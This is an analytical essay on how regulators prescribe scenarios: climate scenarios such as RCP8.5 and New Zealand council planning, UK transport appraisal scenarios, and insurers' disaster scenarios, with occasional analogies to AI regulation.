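Climate modellers had good reasons to use RCP8.5 as an extreme test. *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (Gavin 2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, gives two examples, one of which is the IPCC's description of a world that is 3 or 4°C warmer. The IPCC averaged the results of many models at the point when each reached that level of warming, and enough models reached it only with SSP5-8.5. The emissions don't have to be realistic for this purpose, because the aim is to describe a 4°C world, not to estimate how likely it is.

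In the second example, none of the ice sheet models in one comparison showed Greenland's ice melting as fast as it really was, even with RCP8.5. Gavin argues that a higher forcing than expected may therefore give a more likely outcome. This argument is weaker because it relies on one error cancelling another, and the two may not be the same size. If researchers later correct the ice models but planners keep the high forcing, the projections will be too high. The NGFS avoided this problem by dropping its pessimistic assumptions when it replaced its old damage function.

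A third defence is that lower emissions could still produce the warming people associate with RCP8.5 if the climate is more sensitive than expected, or if oceans and forests absorb less carbon. This is a good reason for a coastal planner to examine severe warming. But it doesn't justify treating RCP8.5's central result as the expected one, because the planner would then be assuming high sensitivity or weak carbon uptake without saying so.

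Gavin also concedes that people misused the scenarios. Consultants and banks treated projections as predictions, and people planning for climate change often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely future.

### Did the lack of probabilities mislead people?

The 2011 overview of the RCPs stated that they were not forecasts and attached no likelihood to any of them. The designers chose an even number of scenarios so that none would be the obvious middle one. But an engineer designing a sea wall needs a figure for sea level and has to choose a scenario to get it. Without probabilities, the word "baseline" was the closest thing to a hint about what to expect.

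The 2026 set again includes no probabilities. Other researchers have published probabilistic projections of emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues object that these rest on subjective judgements that the field does not widely share. Emissions also depend on political choices, which are hard to assign odds to. And if an official probability were wrong, everyone who relied on it would share the error.

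The scenarios' designers meant the highest and lowest emissions scenarios to be as extreme as is plausible, so they expect people to consider them less likely than the ones in between. They also warn that the medium scenario is not a "most likely" one.

The lack of probabilities probably made the misreading easier, but I doubt it was the main cause. The 2011 overview already placed RCP8.5 near the 90th percentile of baselines, but that information either did not reach most users or did not influence them. A probability in the same paper could easily have had as little effect. A warning in the scenario's name would have been harder to miss.

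The new names are better in this respect, because planners learn more from "High" than from "SSP5-8.5". But the set now has seven scenarios, and one is called "Medium", the kind of obvious middle the designers tried to avoid in 2011. Planners may treat it as a forecast despite the warning. Similarly, if an AI regulator told companies to assume 300 attacks a year only to make results comparable, companies and journalists would probably quote 300 as the actual number of attacks.

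### The 2026 scenarios

The scenarios in the new set start from current policies, which governments then weaken, keep or strengthen. The set no longer includes worlds that never had any climate policy. The warming figures below are Hausfather's central estimates, with the range covering the middle 90 per cent of results in brackets.

| Scenario | What happens | Warming in 2100 (°C) | Model that supplied it |
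|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) | GCAM |
| High-to-Low | High emissions until mid-century, then rapid cuts | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) | WITCH |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) | IMAGE |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) | COFFEE |
| Low | Cuts that probably keep warming below 2°C | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM |
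| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as is plausible, then falls | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) | REMIND-MAgPIE |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale removal of carbon dioxide | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) | AIM |

The highest scenarios of the previous three generations all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming. In the new highest scenario, carbon dioxide emissions between 2024 and 2100 are about half those in SSP5-8.5. Utrecht University gives three reasons for the change: emissions in recent years have mostly followed a middle path, renewable energy has become cheap much faster than expected, and governments have introduced some climate policy. The new lowest scenario is higher than before because emissions did not fall after 2020.

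The medium scenario, which represents current policies, is about 1.7°C cooler than the old worst case. Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7°C of that difference to real progress, and the rest to the old scenario never having been a likely path. President Trump's claim that scientists had been wrong leaves out the progress, while the claim that the world has escaped 4.9°C through its own efforts leaves out how unlikely the old scenario was.

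The new High scenario still allows for severe warming. Utrecht University estimates it at about 3.5°C, a little more than Hausfather does, and notes that warming could exceed 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Warming would also continue after 2100 and reach the old worst case's level around 2150. All these figures come from simple climate models. Runs of the full models began in spring 2026 and may produce different results.

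Some critics think even this scenario assumes too much fossil fuel use. In a comment under Gavin's post, Pielke quotes the 2026 paper's statement that the High scenario uses considerably more fossil fuel than the estimated reserves. Reserves include only what companies can extract at current prices and with current technology, so they can grow. But the first serious objection to RCP8.5 was the same doubt about coal.

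#### Fifteen years to replace a scenario

RCP8.5 came out in 2011, and its successor SSP5-8.5 kept the same level of forcing. The designers lowered the top of the range only in 2026, nine years after Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's paper and six after Hausfather and Peters's. Much of the delay arose because many people have to act in turn. In the previous round, the first scenario data came out in 2015 and the last climate model runs finished in 2020. By then, several of the "future" years in the scenarios had already passed. Researchers who study effects on crops or cities had to wait for those runs, so the IPCC's report on impacts could make only limited use of the new scenarios.

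The new round of scenarios was somewhat better. Its emissions match the historical record up to 2023, and modellers published the data in September 2026, but the IPCC report that will use them is not due until 2028 or 2029. Gavin thinks annual updates should be possible with enough funding.

But if the scenarios changed every year, a study from 2027 would not be directly comparable with one from 2029, and groups would have to repeat computationally intensive model runs to keep up. A common scenario becomes more useful as more people use it, but also harder to replace. This problem would be worse for AI regulators because the risks they deal with change faster.

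### A few modelling teams

The IPCC also keeps a database of published scenarios, which it uses to describe the range of possible emissions and the routes to climate targets. Integrated assessment models are large and take years to build, so few teams can contribute. Those teams could follow one another's assumptions even though no regulator prescribes them.

Counting the entries in such a database can overstate how much independent evidence it contains. If six teams submit five scenarios each and a seventh submits thirty that all have heavy coal use, half of the database reflects the seventh team's view of coal, even if the other six disagree. If the errors in those thirty scenarios are strongly correlated, they also provide much less evidence than thirty independent ones would.

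A percentile in the database is therefore not a probability. RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile because about nine in ten published baselines had lower forcing, not because the world had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding it. The estimate of 0.7°C of real progress has the same weakness, because Hausfather and colleagues calculated it from the average of the baselines in the IPCC's database. They acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened without the progress, and support their figure with two outside estimates of 3.5 and 3.6°C from before the Paris Agreement of 2015.

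The scenarios for climate models also come from a small group. The candidates for the RCPs came from seven teams, and the 2026 set uses seven models, one per scenario. Older versions of four of these models (GCAM, IMAGE, AIM and MESSAGE) supplied the four RCPs fifteen years earlier. This overlap doesn't prove that the teams think alike. Using a different model for each scenario guarantees some variety, but it also makes each scenario depend heavily on one team's model. The designers asked for more than one version of each scenario where possible, which would let researchers check how much the choice of team matters.

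Different teams can still share an assumption. The four RCPs came from four teams, but all assumed that countries would control air pollution more strictly as they became richer. The scenarios therefore covered a narrower range of air pollution than the wider literature, and the 2011 overview warned that researchers could not use them to study a future with weak controls.

A more important assumption in all the 2026 scenarios is that climate change does not affect the economies that produce the emissions. The designers chose this so that other researchers could add the damage later without counting it twice. They acknowledge that the assumption matters most in the high scenarios, where floods and heat would do the most harm. If severe warming shrank the world economy, emissions might be lower than in the High scenario, but governments might also have less money for clean energy. The seven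 scenarios cannot show which effect would be larger.

Pielke argues that the best protection is a wide range of assumptions, because nobody knows in advance which will prove wrong. In his account, the range of official baselines became narrower and more extreme after 2011, which made the eventual correction larger. This suggests that an AI regulator should choose scenarios with different assumptions about attackers and technology, rather than versions of one scenario that differ only in their numbers.

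### New Zealand's councils

New Zealand extended the use of the highest scenario from research to local planning. Since 30 November 2022, councils have had to "have regard to" a national adaptation plan when they write planning documents. The plan recommended that they assess hazards with at least two scenarios, the middle-of-the-road SSP2-4.5 and the highest, SSP5-8.5, or the equivalent RCPs. The average sea-level rise around New Zealand by 2100 would be 0.57 metres under SSP2-4.5 and 0.83 metres under SSP5-8.5, before allowing for land that is rising or sinking.

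The duty is fairly weak. The Ministry for the Environment's *National adaptation plan and emissions reduction plan* (2022) explains that councils must give the plan genuine thought and will usually have to give reasons for their decision, but may choose not to follow it. This is a softer version of a rule that sets a default and requires justification for departing from it.

The ministry's guidance also repeated the common misreading by describing SSP5-8.5 as broadly in line with emissions-reduction practice over the past few decades, two years after Hausfather and Peters criticised that view in *Nature*. When the plan came out in August 2022, an expert quoted on the news site Scoop had called its emphasis on the high scenario "poor advice" because the scenario relied on a fivefold increase in coal use.

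The scenario then spread through other documents. The Ministry for the Environment's *The use of high-end climate scenarios within New Zealand's regulatory framework*, a June 2024 briefing for ministers, describes how climate scenarios pass from national and regional plans into codes of practice and design standards, which can affect whether someone gets permission to build and on what conditions. The ministry defended SSP5-8.5 as a stress test that shows when and how badly climate change could affect an area. But a designer who works from a code of practice sees the required number without the reasons for it. For example, Auckland Council's *Climate change scenarios* (2025) set 3.5°C as the minimum warming for projects to assume, although the city's climate plan had taken that figure from RCP8.5, an extreme scenario.

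On the Kāpiti Coast, north of Wellington, residents complained that hazard notes on their property files relied on RCP8.5, and blamed the notes for falling house prices and sharply rising insurance premiums. About forty people protested in June 2024. Their complaints don't show how much the choice of scenario affected prices, since a house near a rising sea may also lose value when the hazard is assessed under the lower-emissions SSP2-4.5.

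In July 2026 the minister for climate change and local government wrote to all councils (Watts, 2026). The minister called the high scenarios less likely but useful for stress tests, and told councils to keep using a range that included them. The letter was milder than Pielke's summary of it as an instruction to stop planning around RCP8.5. Councils must also name the scenario they use as their main planning assumption, explain the choice, and disclose what the higher assumptions cost. Each council therefore has to judge which future to plan for, although the scientists who wrote the scenarios declined to say how likely each one was.

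The councils' association, LGNZ (2026), replied that it knew of no evidence that councils were widely relying on high-end scenarios wrongly. They had followed the government's own guidance because there was no national standard. It added that councils face legal risk for their decisions. This may explain why a weak duty had such a strong effect, since a council that is sued can point to the ministry if it followed official guidance but has to defend its own reasons in court if it didn't. An AI company's lawyers would probably advise it to follow a reference scenario for the same reason, even if the scenario was only a default.

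The government has been slow to settle which climate scenarios councils should use. In 2024 the ministry was reviewing the ones in use, and it suggested that national rules planned for mid-2025 could standardise them. Two years later, officials were to review council practices again, according to interest.co.nz's *Government wants 'proportionate, evidence-based, value for money' decisions from councils*. Meanwhile, Auckland updated its guidance in May 2026. Auckland Council's *Climate change scenarios* (2026) explains that the new version replaced projections based on the RCP generation of climate models with ones from the SSP generation. Scientists had published the design of the next set of scenarios a month earlier.

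Another New Zealand rule is likely to stay current for longer because it doesn't name particular SSPs or RCPs. It requires about 200 large financial institutions to analyse one scenario with 1.5°C of warming, one with at least 3°C and a third of their choice. The rule therefore doesn't need to change now that SSP5-8.5 has been retired, although firms that choose different 3°C scenarios will be harder to compare. LGNZ wants more uniformity for councils. It asked for common terms, maps and methods of risk assessment, but each community would still decide how much risk to accept.

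## Prescribed forecasts in UK transport planning

The UK's Department for Transport goes further than New Zealand's ministry. A council or company that wants public money for a road or railway must assess the project against the department's forecast of population, jobs and other things that affect travel. The rules also required seven common alternatives to that forecast until December 2025, when the department relaxed that requirement.

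### Why the department fixes the inputs

Promoters, the organisations that propose transport schemes, have to estimate how a scheme would affect travellers. They start with a computer model of the local transport network. *The Use of Scenarios in Transport Modelling and Appraisal*, a review by Rohr and Batley that the department published in June 2026, describes the usual four steps. The model estimates how many trips start and end in each area, matches starting points to destinations, divides the trips between cars, trains and other means of travel, and assigns them to routes. The promoter runs the model for a future year with and without the scheme, and the difference between the two results is the scheme's estimated effect.

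Promoters then put a monetary value on travellers' time savings and other effects. They add up the benefits over a standard 60 years, giving less weight to later ones, and compare the total with the cost. The department calls a scheme poor value if it returns less than £1 in benefits for each £1 spent, low value from £1 to £1.50, medium from £1.50 to £2 and high from £2 to £4.

These results depend heavily on how many people will travel. A bypass relieves more congestion in a growing region than in a shrinking one, so a promoter that chose its own population forecast could make a weak scheme look good. Even if promoters were honest, ministers could not compare their results if they used different forecasts, as with Developers A and B.

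Most of the fixed inputs are national. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M4 Forecasting and Uncertainty* (2025), part of its Transport Analysis Guidance (TAG), tells promoters to take growth in population, households and jobs from one official dataset. The TAG data book supplies income growth, fuel costs and the value of an hour saved. Its national assumptions are a strict default, which promoters should not normally change without "very strong evidence".

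Promoters have more control over local inputs, such as whether to assume that a developer will build 1,000 homes beside the route. They classify each local plan as near certain, more than likely, reasonably foreseeable or hypothetical, and normally include only the first two groups. They should also keep total growth across a suitable area in line with the official figures. A promoter can therefore assume that more of the expected growth will occur beside its road, but cannot freely add to the total.

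This division makes sense because a council knows more than the ministry about local housing plans but no more about national income. Promoters still have plenty of room for judgement, and two schemes with identical national inputs can get different results because one promoter was more optimistic about a housing estate. According to the department, evaluations of completed schemes often suggest that benefits are extremely sensitive to local uncertainties.

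### The core scenario

The official inputs and the likely local plans make up the core scenario. Every scheme needs a core result, so that ministers have a "common comparator" for all projects. The Department for Transport's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026) adds that a core scenario focuses decision-makers and prevents "cherry picking".

The core scenario uses official central projections and includes only "firm and funded" policies, meaning those the government has committed to and, where necessary, committed money for. It leaves out other policies even if they seem likely. If ministers were expected to start charging drivers by the mile but had not yet committed to it, the core scenario would assume no charge, and every road scheme's traffic forecast would probably be too high. The advantage is that promoters do not have to guess what ministers will do.

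The department acknowledges that the core scenario is one of many possible outcomes and not a statistical average of them. It expects many surprises over the decades that a road or railway lasts. The core scenario's main purpose is to treat schemes alike.

It may not fully achieve even that if an official input is wrong. A wrong number of attacks did not change the ranking of Developers A and B, but transport inputs affect some schemes more than others. The department notes that public transport use is less sensitive than car travel to fuel prices and income. If fuel turns out cheaper than forecast, more people will drive than every promoter assumed. Roads would then probably relieve more congestion than expected, and railways might attract fewer passengers, so the shared error would have favoured railways over roads.

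An AI regulator would have the same problem with an input that matters more for some models than for others. For example, the number of attackers who can run a model on their own computers matters mainly for models that anyone can download.

Experts disagree about whether a central forecast is useful. Supporters value it as a baseline for comparing projects, as Rohr and Batley explain, while critics think it creates a false sense of certainty when nobody knows which future is likely. The Leitch Report made this criticism in 1977, when it warned the ministry never to appear to defend a single figure "as if it were uniquely correct" (quoted in Batley, 2018, *Uncertainty Stocktake*). In 2013 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, recommended using ranges instead of a single estimate in the economic case for the HS2 high-speed railway.

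Both sides have a point, because ministers need common assumptions to rank schemes and a range of assumptions to decide whether a scheme is worth building.

### The seven common scenarios

In 2022 the department published seven "common analytical scenarios" to show how schemes would perform under other assumptions. The last column of the table gives the department's example of how a promoter might report the results for an imaginary scheme that returns £1.50 per pound in the core scenario.

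| Scenario | What happens | Benefits per £1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| High economy | Productivity recovers and immigration rises; national output in 2050 is 28 per cent above the core | £2.10 |
| Low economy | Productivity stays weak and immigration is low; output in 2050 is 21 per cent below the core | £1.10 |
| Regional | People leave London and the surrounding regions for cheaper housing | £2.00 |
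| Behavioural change | People work and shop online more, and fewer young people drive | £1.20 |
| Technology | Driverless cars make up as much as half of the fleet by 2047 | £2.00 |
| Vehicle-led decarbonisation | Electric vehicles spread and stay cheap to run, so traffic grows | £1.80 |
| Mode-balanced decarbonisation | Electric vehicles spread but cost as much to run as petrol ones, so public transport keeps its share of trips | £1.40 |

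The imaginary scheme never loses money, but it is low value in three of the seven scenarios. Promoters should give each scenario equal prominence and avoid suggesting that one is more likely than another. The RAC Foundation's *Traffic expected to grow under all scenarios, DfT* (2023) reports that traffic in England and Wales would grow by 22 per cent between 2025 and 2060 in the core scenario, 8 per cent in the lowest and 54 per cent in the highest.

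Some of the scenarios change several inputs together, which matters because errors can add up. Batley describes a formula from a 1980 study by Ashley for the error in a model's forecast. With two inputs, it becomes

*e*² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*

Here *a* is the error in forecast traffic from getting population wrong, *b* is the error from getting income wrong, and *r* is the correlation between the two. If *a* is 6 percentage points and *b* is 8, the total error is 10 points when the two are unrelated and 14 when they always move together. A promoter that tested one input at a time would see only the separate errors of 6 and 8 points. The high economy scenario avoids this by raising output, population and employment together. But Rohr and Batley note that some of the other scenarios change only one factor, which makes them more like a test of a single input.

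Rohr and Batley found that no other country had developed a set of scenarios like this one for assessing transport schemes. Two Norwegian studies had concluded that one would be useful because it would save municipalities time and give them a consistent framework. In Britain, common scenarios took a lot of time and money to produce, and they reduce the work for promoters partly by moving it to the ministry.

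It is unclear whether the scenarios improved decisions. None of the papers in the review showed how scenario analysis had affected a decision. Rohr and Batley recommended a formal evaluation of how people had used the seven scenarios, but the department had already changed the rule by then.

### The change in December 2025

According to the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2025), the seven common scenarios had been mandatory. In October 2025 the department announced a new rule, which took effect that December. Promoters must still carry out scenario analysis but may use their own scenarios, and those that have none must use the common set. The core scenario remains compulsory for everyone.

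The Department for Transport's *Summary of upcoming changes to uncertainty scenario guidance* (2025) attributes the changes mainly to user reports that the common scenarios did not work for everyone and that the 2022 data were out of date. The department also wanted more relevant scenarios and better coverage of neglected subjects such as freight, walking and cycling. Its *Appraisal, Modelling and Evaluation Strategy* (2026) adds that decision-makers could find the approach hard to interpret.

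Along with the new rule, the department published new data for five of the seven scenarios and said this would be the last set in that format. It did not rerun its national traffic model for the updated scenarios, so a promoter using the low economy scenario could have population figures from 2025 but national traffic projections from 2022. In January 2026 a minister told Parliament that the department did not expect to publish new projections that year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Road Traffic* (2026).

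A table in the Department for Transport's May 2026 toolkit left out a word and so restored the old mandate on paper. It required promoters' scenarios to follow the guidance "and be the common analytical scenarios". The department corrected this to "can be" in July, about two months later.

The replacement will take several years to develop. The Department for Transport intends to keep a core scenario and some form of high and low scenarios, and to ask what someone would have to believe to expect a scheme to succeed or fail. In August 2026, it updated *TAG uncertainty scenarios* (2025), its page on the upcoming changes, with information about research on uncertainty in a "digital twin", a computer replica of the transport system.

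### Rules for promoters' own scenarios

Letting promoters write their own scenarios could bring back the cherry-picking that the core scenario was meant to prevent. The Department for Transport has several rules against this. A promoter first writes between five and eight short narratives, each answering what would have to be true for the scheme to fall into either the highest or the lowest category of value for money. The most extreme answers become the upper and lower scenarios. This makes promoters describe how their own scheme could fail, which a list of common scenarios does not.

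Under the second rule, growth in traffic or trips must be at least 50 per cent higher in the upper case than in the core scenario, and at least 50 per cent lower in the lower case.

Promoters must also justify their choice of scenarios. For schemes costing more than about £500m, they should normally develop a varied and detailed set of their own scenarios, and the department will ask why they chose them. Promoters who use only some of the common scenarios must explain why they left out the others. One acceptable reason is that they considered those scenarios at an earlier stage.

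A hypothetical £100m bypass shows how the minimum distance works. The road it would relieve carries 20,000 vehicles a day in 2025. In the core scenario, traffic grows by 22 per cent by 2060. Growth must therefore be at most 11 per cent in the low scenario and at least 33 per cent in the high one.

| Scenario | Growth by 2060 | Vehicles a day in 2060 | Benefits | Value for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
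| Low | 11% | 22,200 | £90m | Poor |
| Core | 22% | 24,400 | £160m | Medium |
| High | 33% | 26,600 | £240m | High |

Benefits rise faster than traffic here because delays get worse quickly as a road fills up. Without the rule, the promoter could have presented growth of 20 per cent as its pessimistic case and reported that the bypass was good value in every scenario.

The first version of this rule, in the December 2025 guidance, mistakenly set the benchmark at 50 per cent more or less travel *demand* than in the core scenario, instead of 50 per cent more or less *growth* in demand. For the bypass, this would have meant 12,200 vehicles a day in the low scenario, 39 per cent fewer than in 2025, and 36,600 in the high scenario. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming changes* (2026) announced the correction in April, and it took effect in May.

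Even the corrected rule is weak when the core scenario contains little growth. If core traffic grows by 4 per cent, the low and high scenarios need growth of only 2 and 6 per cent, which hardly tests the scheme. If core traffic does not grow at all, the rule does not require the scenarios to differ.

Promoters of smaller schemes can use a simpler pair of high and low growth scenarios, which avoids this problem. For road traffic, they add to or subtract from the core forecast a share of the traffic in the starting year. According to the Department for Transport, that share is

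4% × √*t*

where *t* is the number of years since the start. It is 4 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after 16 years, and it stops rising at 24 per cent after 36 years. The department suggests 3.5 per cent in place of 4 for models that combine cars and public transport, but admits that no evidence supports this figure.

For the bypass in 2060, 35 years after the start, the share is about 24 per cent of 20,000, or about 4,700 vehicles, so the low and high forecasts are about 19,700 and 29,100 vehicles a day. That range is more than twice as wide as the minimum for promoters' own scenarios. Under the growth rule alone, a very large scheme could pass a milder test than a small one that used the formula. The requirement to look for conditions in which the scheme would fail may widen the range, but it depends more on the promoter's honesty than the formula does.

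### When official forecasts go wrong

The square root in the formula would make sense if each year's forecasting error were independent of the last, so that some errors cancelled out, but a mistake about the trend would add up over time. Suppose the official forecast overstates each year's growth by one per cent of the traffic in the starting year. After 16 years the total error is 16 per cent, the most the formula allows. After 36 years it is 36 per cent, when the formula allows only 24. Every road scheme using the forecast would have the same error, and the standard low scenario would not reveal it.

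The pandemic caused a different problem. When the common scenarios were published in 2022, the behavioural change scenario had the lowest travel demand. Demand fell during the pandemic, but by less in the short term than this scenario indicated. The Department for Transport now warns that the scenario is unlikely to produce the lowest demand in a model that starts from post-pandemic conditions.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose travel before the pandemic is 100. The behavioural scenario has it falling to 90 by 2025, then growing by 6 per cent over 20 years to about 95. The low economy scenario has it staying at 100 until 2025, then growing by 2 per cent to 102. Actual travel in 2025 is 96. A promoter who updates the starting point applies only the later growth, which gives 102 in the behavioural scenario and 98 in the low economy one. The behavioural scenario now gives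 the higher figure, although it was supposed to test for low demand.

The department therefore advises promoters to use the low economy or low growth scenario as the lower limit, even if they also test behavioural change. Without this advice, promoters who relied on the old low-demand scenario would all have tested their schemes against demand that was not low enough. AI capability scenarios can also become outdated. For example, the ransomware study has a scenario with an AI as good as the best of October 2025, which is no longer the best available.

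Official population figures also change. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* on appraisal data notes that its newest projection lies between those in its November 2023 and November 2024 updates, so the official figure moved in one direction and then part of the way back. Each revision can change the estimated benefits of every scheme that uses the projection, even when a scheme's promoter has learned nothing new about it. A promoter whose scheme is near the boundary between two categories could gain or lose depending on when it submits its case.

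Ashley suggested measuring the usual size of such errors by comparing past forecasts of population and employment over about 20 years with what actually happened. He thought the errors would roughly follow a normal distribution, so forecasters could use them to estimate how wrong a new forecast might be. Fuel prices were harder to predict because past prices are a poor guide to future ones. Batley reports that Ashley therefore recommended using the ministry's official fuel costs, which would give all forecasts the same figures for this input.

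A second model can reveal only some errors. Rohr and Batley describe how Ives and colleagues compared the department's models with one that researchers had built for several kinds of infrastructure, using scenarios from the National Infrastructure Commission, a government adviser. Over 25 years, road traffic grew by 21 to 34 per cent in the department's models and by 30 to 45 per cent in the other. Rail journeys grew by 11 to 33 per cent in the department's models and by 11 to 27 per cent in the other.

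Ives and colleagues concluded that the results were broadly comparable, particularly once they allowed for differences in the inputs. That seems generous for roads, where the two ranges barely overlap. The gap may be because only the second model included driverless cars. Comparing the models could therefore reveal an assumption on which they differed, but it could not show whether the scenarios' population projections were right, because both models relied on them.

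### Promoters' optimism

Prescribing national inputs does not stop promoters from being too optimistic about their own schemes. A rail promoter can use the official population forecast and still underestimate the cost of a tunnel. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to assessing public spending, calls this tendency optimism bias and describes it as demonstrated and systematic. It affects estimates of building and running costs, project duration and benefits.

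The Department for Transport blames part of the problem on the "inside view", in which a project team estimates each task from what it knows about its own plans and overlooks things that commonly go wrong. The remedy is reference class forecasting, which starts with the record of similar projects.

Suppose a promoter estimates that a new station will cost £50m and bring benefits of £100m, a return of £2 per pound. If similar stations have cost on average 40 per cent more than their promoters expected, the ministry raises the estimate to £70m. The return falls to £1.43, and the station drops from the boundary between medium and high value to low value. The 40 per cent increase is also prescribed, but it comes from past results rather than an official forecast.

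Optimism is one possible explanation for a record of overruns, but costs can also rise because of events that no careful planner would have foreseen. The way ministers choose schemes can also lead to disappointing results, even if every promoter is honest. Suppose ten schemes would each return £1.50 per pound spent, but their promoters make honest errors and give estimates ranging from £1 to £2. If ministers fund the three schemes with the highest estimates, all three will probably return less than forecast.

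Common inputs help with the last problem because they remove one reason for estimates to differ. If all promoters use the same population forecast, ministers will not pick one of the ten schemes just because its promoter used a higher forecast than the others. They will still tend to favour schemes with errors that happen to make them look better in the parts that promoters estimate themselves.

A standard increase in costs also invites gaming. A promoter that knows the ministry will add 40 per cent can cut its estimate for the station from £50m to £36m, which brings the adjusted figure back to about £50m. A promoter whose estimate was realistic from the start would look worse than a careless one. The ministry can detect gaming only by comparing estimates with final costs.

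An independent review of the Department for Transport's guidance found it a sound basis for spending decisions but said the analysis of project costs deserved more attention. The department has since promised a study of how cost estimates compare with actual costs.

An AI regulator could build a similar record by having developers register predictions before a release and checking them afterwards. Developers might predict, for example, how often users will get round a safeguard. This would work for common failures, but catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to provide a reference class.

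## Disaster scenarios prescribed for insurers

Insurers have no long record against which to check their forecasts of losses from large terrorist attacks, which are rare and seldom repeat a pattern. So each year the US Treasury describes a fictional attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, runs a similar exercise for many kinds of disaster and limits how much its members may lose in them. In August 2026, three writers proposed that the US government do the same for severe AI risks.

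### The Treasury's fictional attacks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and has the government share the largest losses. An insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, and can recover the money later through a surcharge on commercial policies. The programme covers losses of up to $100bn a year.

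The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that insurers usually predict losses from past claims, but terrorism has produced too few claims for this. Since 2017 the Treasury has therefore included a hypothetical attack in its annual data call. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) makes reporting compulsory but exempts smaller insurers from the scenario questions. The large domestic insurers that responded in 2026 accounted for at least 99.7 per cent of that group's premiums.

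The U.S. Treasury's form, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), describes a hypothetical attack on Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up 70 metres above the ground, at coordinates given to six decimal places. At the same time, they use malware to disable a large cloud provider, a company that runs other firms' computing.

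| Part of the attack | What the Treasury fixes | What the insurer works out |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 100% damage within 100 metres, 50% up to 300 metres, 25% up to 500 metres, plus some fire | Which buildings it insures there, and for how much |
| Workers | 40% of the workers it covers in the zone die; set shares of the others suffer disabilities | How many it covers there, and what it would owe |
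| Cloud services | A quarter return after 18 hours, half after 36, three quarters after 72 and all after 168 | Which customers would lose income, and which have backups |

An insurer with a $40m building 200 metres from the explosion therefore reports $20m of damage, plus a smaller loss from fire. It doesn't have to estimate how well the walls would withstand the blast or how likely the attack is. It then divides its total loss among its customers, itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government.

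The government mainly learns who would pay for the losses. The 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, would have cost insurers about $1.5bn. The government would have covered about two thirds of the losses of "captives", insurers that companies set up to insure themselves, but none of the losses of large domestic insurers. The Ashburn attack would have cost about $14.6bn, and every group would have received government money, about $4.8bn in all. Losses rose about tenfold because the scenario changed, so the increase doesn't measure any change in the danger of terrorism.

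Insurers have little reason to game these scenarios. Their answers don't affect their deductibles, and an outside company combines or anonymises the answers before the Treasury sees them. Insurers also can't rearrange their portfolios in response, because the Ashburn attack is set on 10 June 2025, nine months before the Treasury's notice, and they report on the policies they had in force that day. The Fed once protected its bank stress tests in the same way.

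The Ashburn total, however, may not describe any single attack, because each insurer chose the cloud provider whose failure would hurt it most. Suppose one insurer would lose $400m if provider P failed and $100m if provider Q did, while another would lose $100m and $300m. They would report $700m together, but the worst single attack would cost them $500m. The rule works well for finding each insurer's weak point, but it makes the national total too high. The overstatement could be large, since cyber losses made up almost $13bn of the $14.6bn.

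### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Lloyd's is a marketplace in which separate groups of investors, called syndicates, insure risks. Its *Realistic Disaster Scenarios* describes three sets of scenarios, which test both individual syndicates and the whole market. Every syndicate must estimate its losses from the compulsory events, to which most of the market could be exposed. Syndicates report some other events only if their losses would exceed a threshold. They also report two scenarios of their own, called Alternative A and Alternative B.

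According to Lloyd's, a syndicate's loss in a prescribed scenario, before reinsurance, must not exceed 80 per cent of the sum of its required capital and expected profit. After reinsurance, the limit is 30 per cent. A syndicate with £200m of required capital and £20m of expected profit could lose at most £176m before reinsurance and £66m after it. If a compulsory event would cost it £170m and its reinsurers would pay £110m, its net loss of £60m would be within both limits. Syndicates file results twice a year and must warn Lloyd's in advance if they expect to exceed a limit.

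The limits don't apply to Alternatives A and B if the syndicate has its own risk model. This exemption is sensible, because a syndicate that faced a penalty for a bad result would have a reason to write a mild scenario. Lloyd's does apply the limits to the scenarios written by syndicates that use its standard model, because it considers that these scenarios better capture the specific risks of their business. Those syndicates therefore have a reason to write mild ones. From 2027, Lloyd's will require syndicates to describe Alternatives A and B in words, which should make mild scenarios easier to spot.

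Lloyd's regularly reviews the list of events and consults the market about it. In January 2026, a panel of the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the market's underwriters, discussed new compulsory scenarios for credit and political risk, including a limited war in the South China Sea and a "doom loop" in credit markets (LMA, 2026). The panel found it hard to get firms to classify industries consistently. Two syndicates could put the same customer in different sectors, which would make their results harder to compare.

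The list includes cyber events. CIR Magazine's *CyberCube launches three scenarios for Lloyd's RDS* reports that CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, designed three: a power cut caused by hackers, a widespread malware attack and a cloud outage. Its staff had also helped syndicates calculate their results for three years running. If CyberCube underestimates how far malware spreads, the mistake could affect both the scenario and the syndicates' results.

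### Where prescribed disasters fall short

A prescribed list of disasters does not cover every disaster, and it often omits some of the losses from those it includes. The Ashburn scenario excludes ransom payments, legal liability and regulatory fines. The Treasury has asked about liability only once, in 2020, because it is hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack. But liability accounted for 12 per cent of the losses from the September 11 attacks, according to one estimate cited by the Federal Insurance Office.

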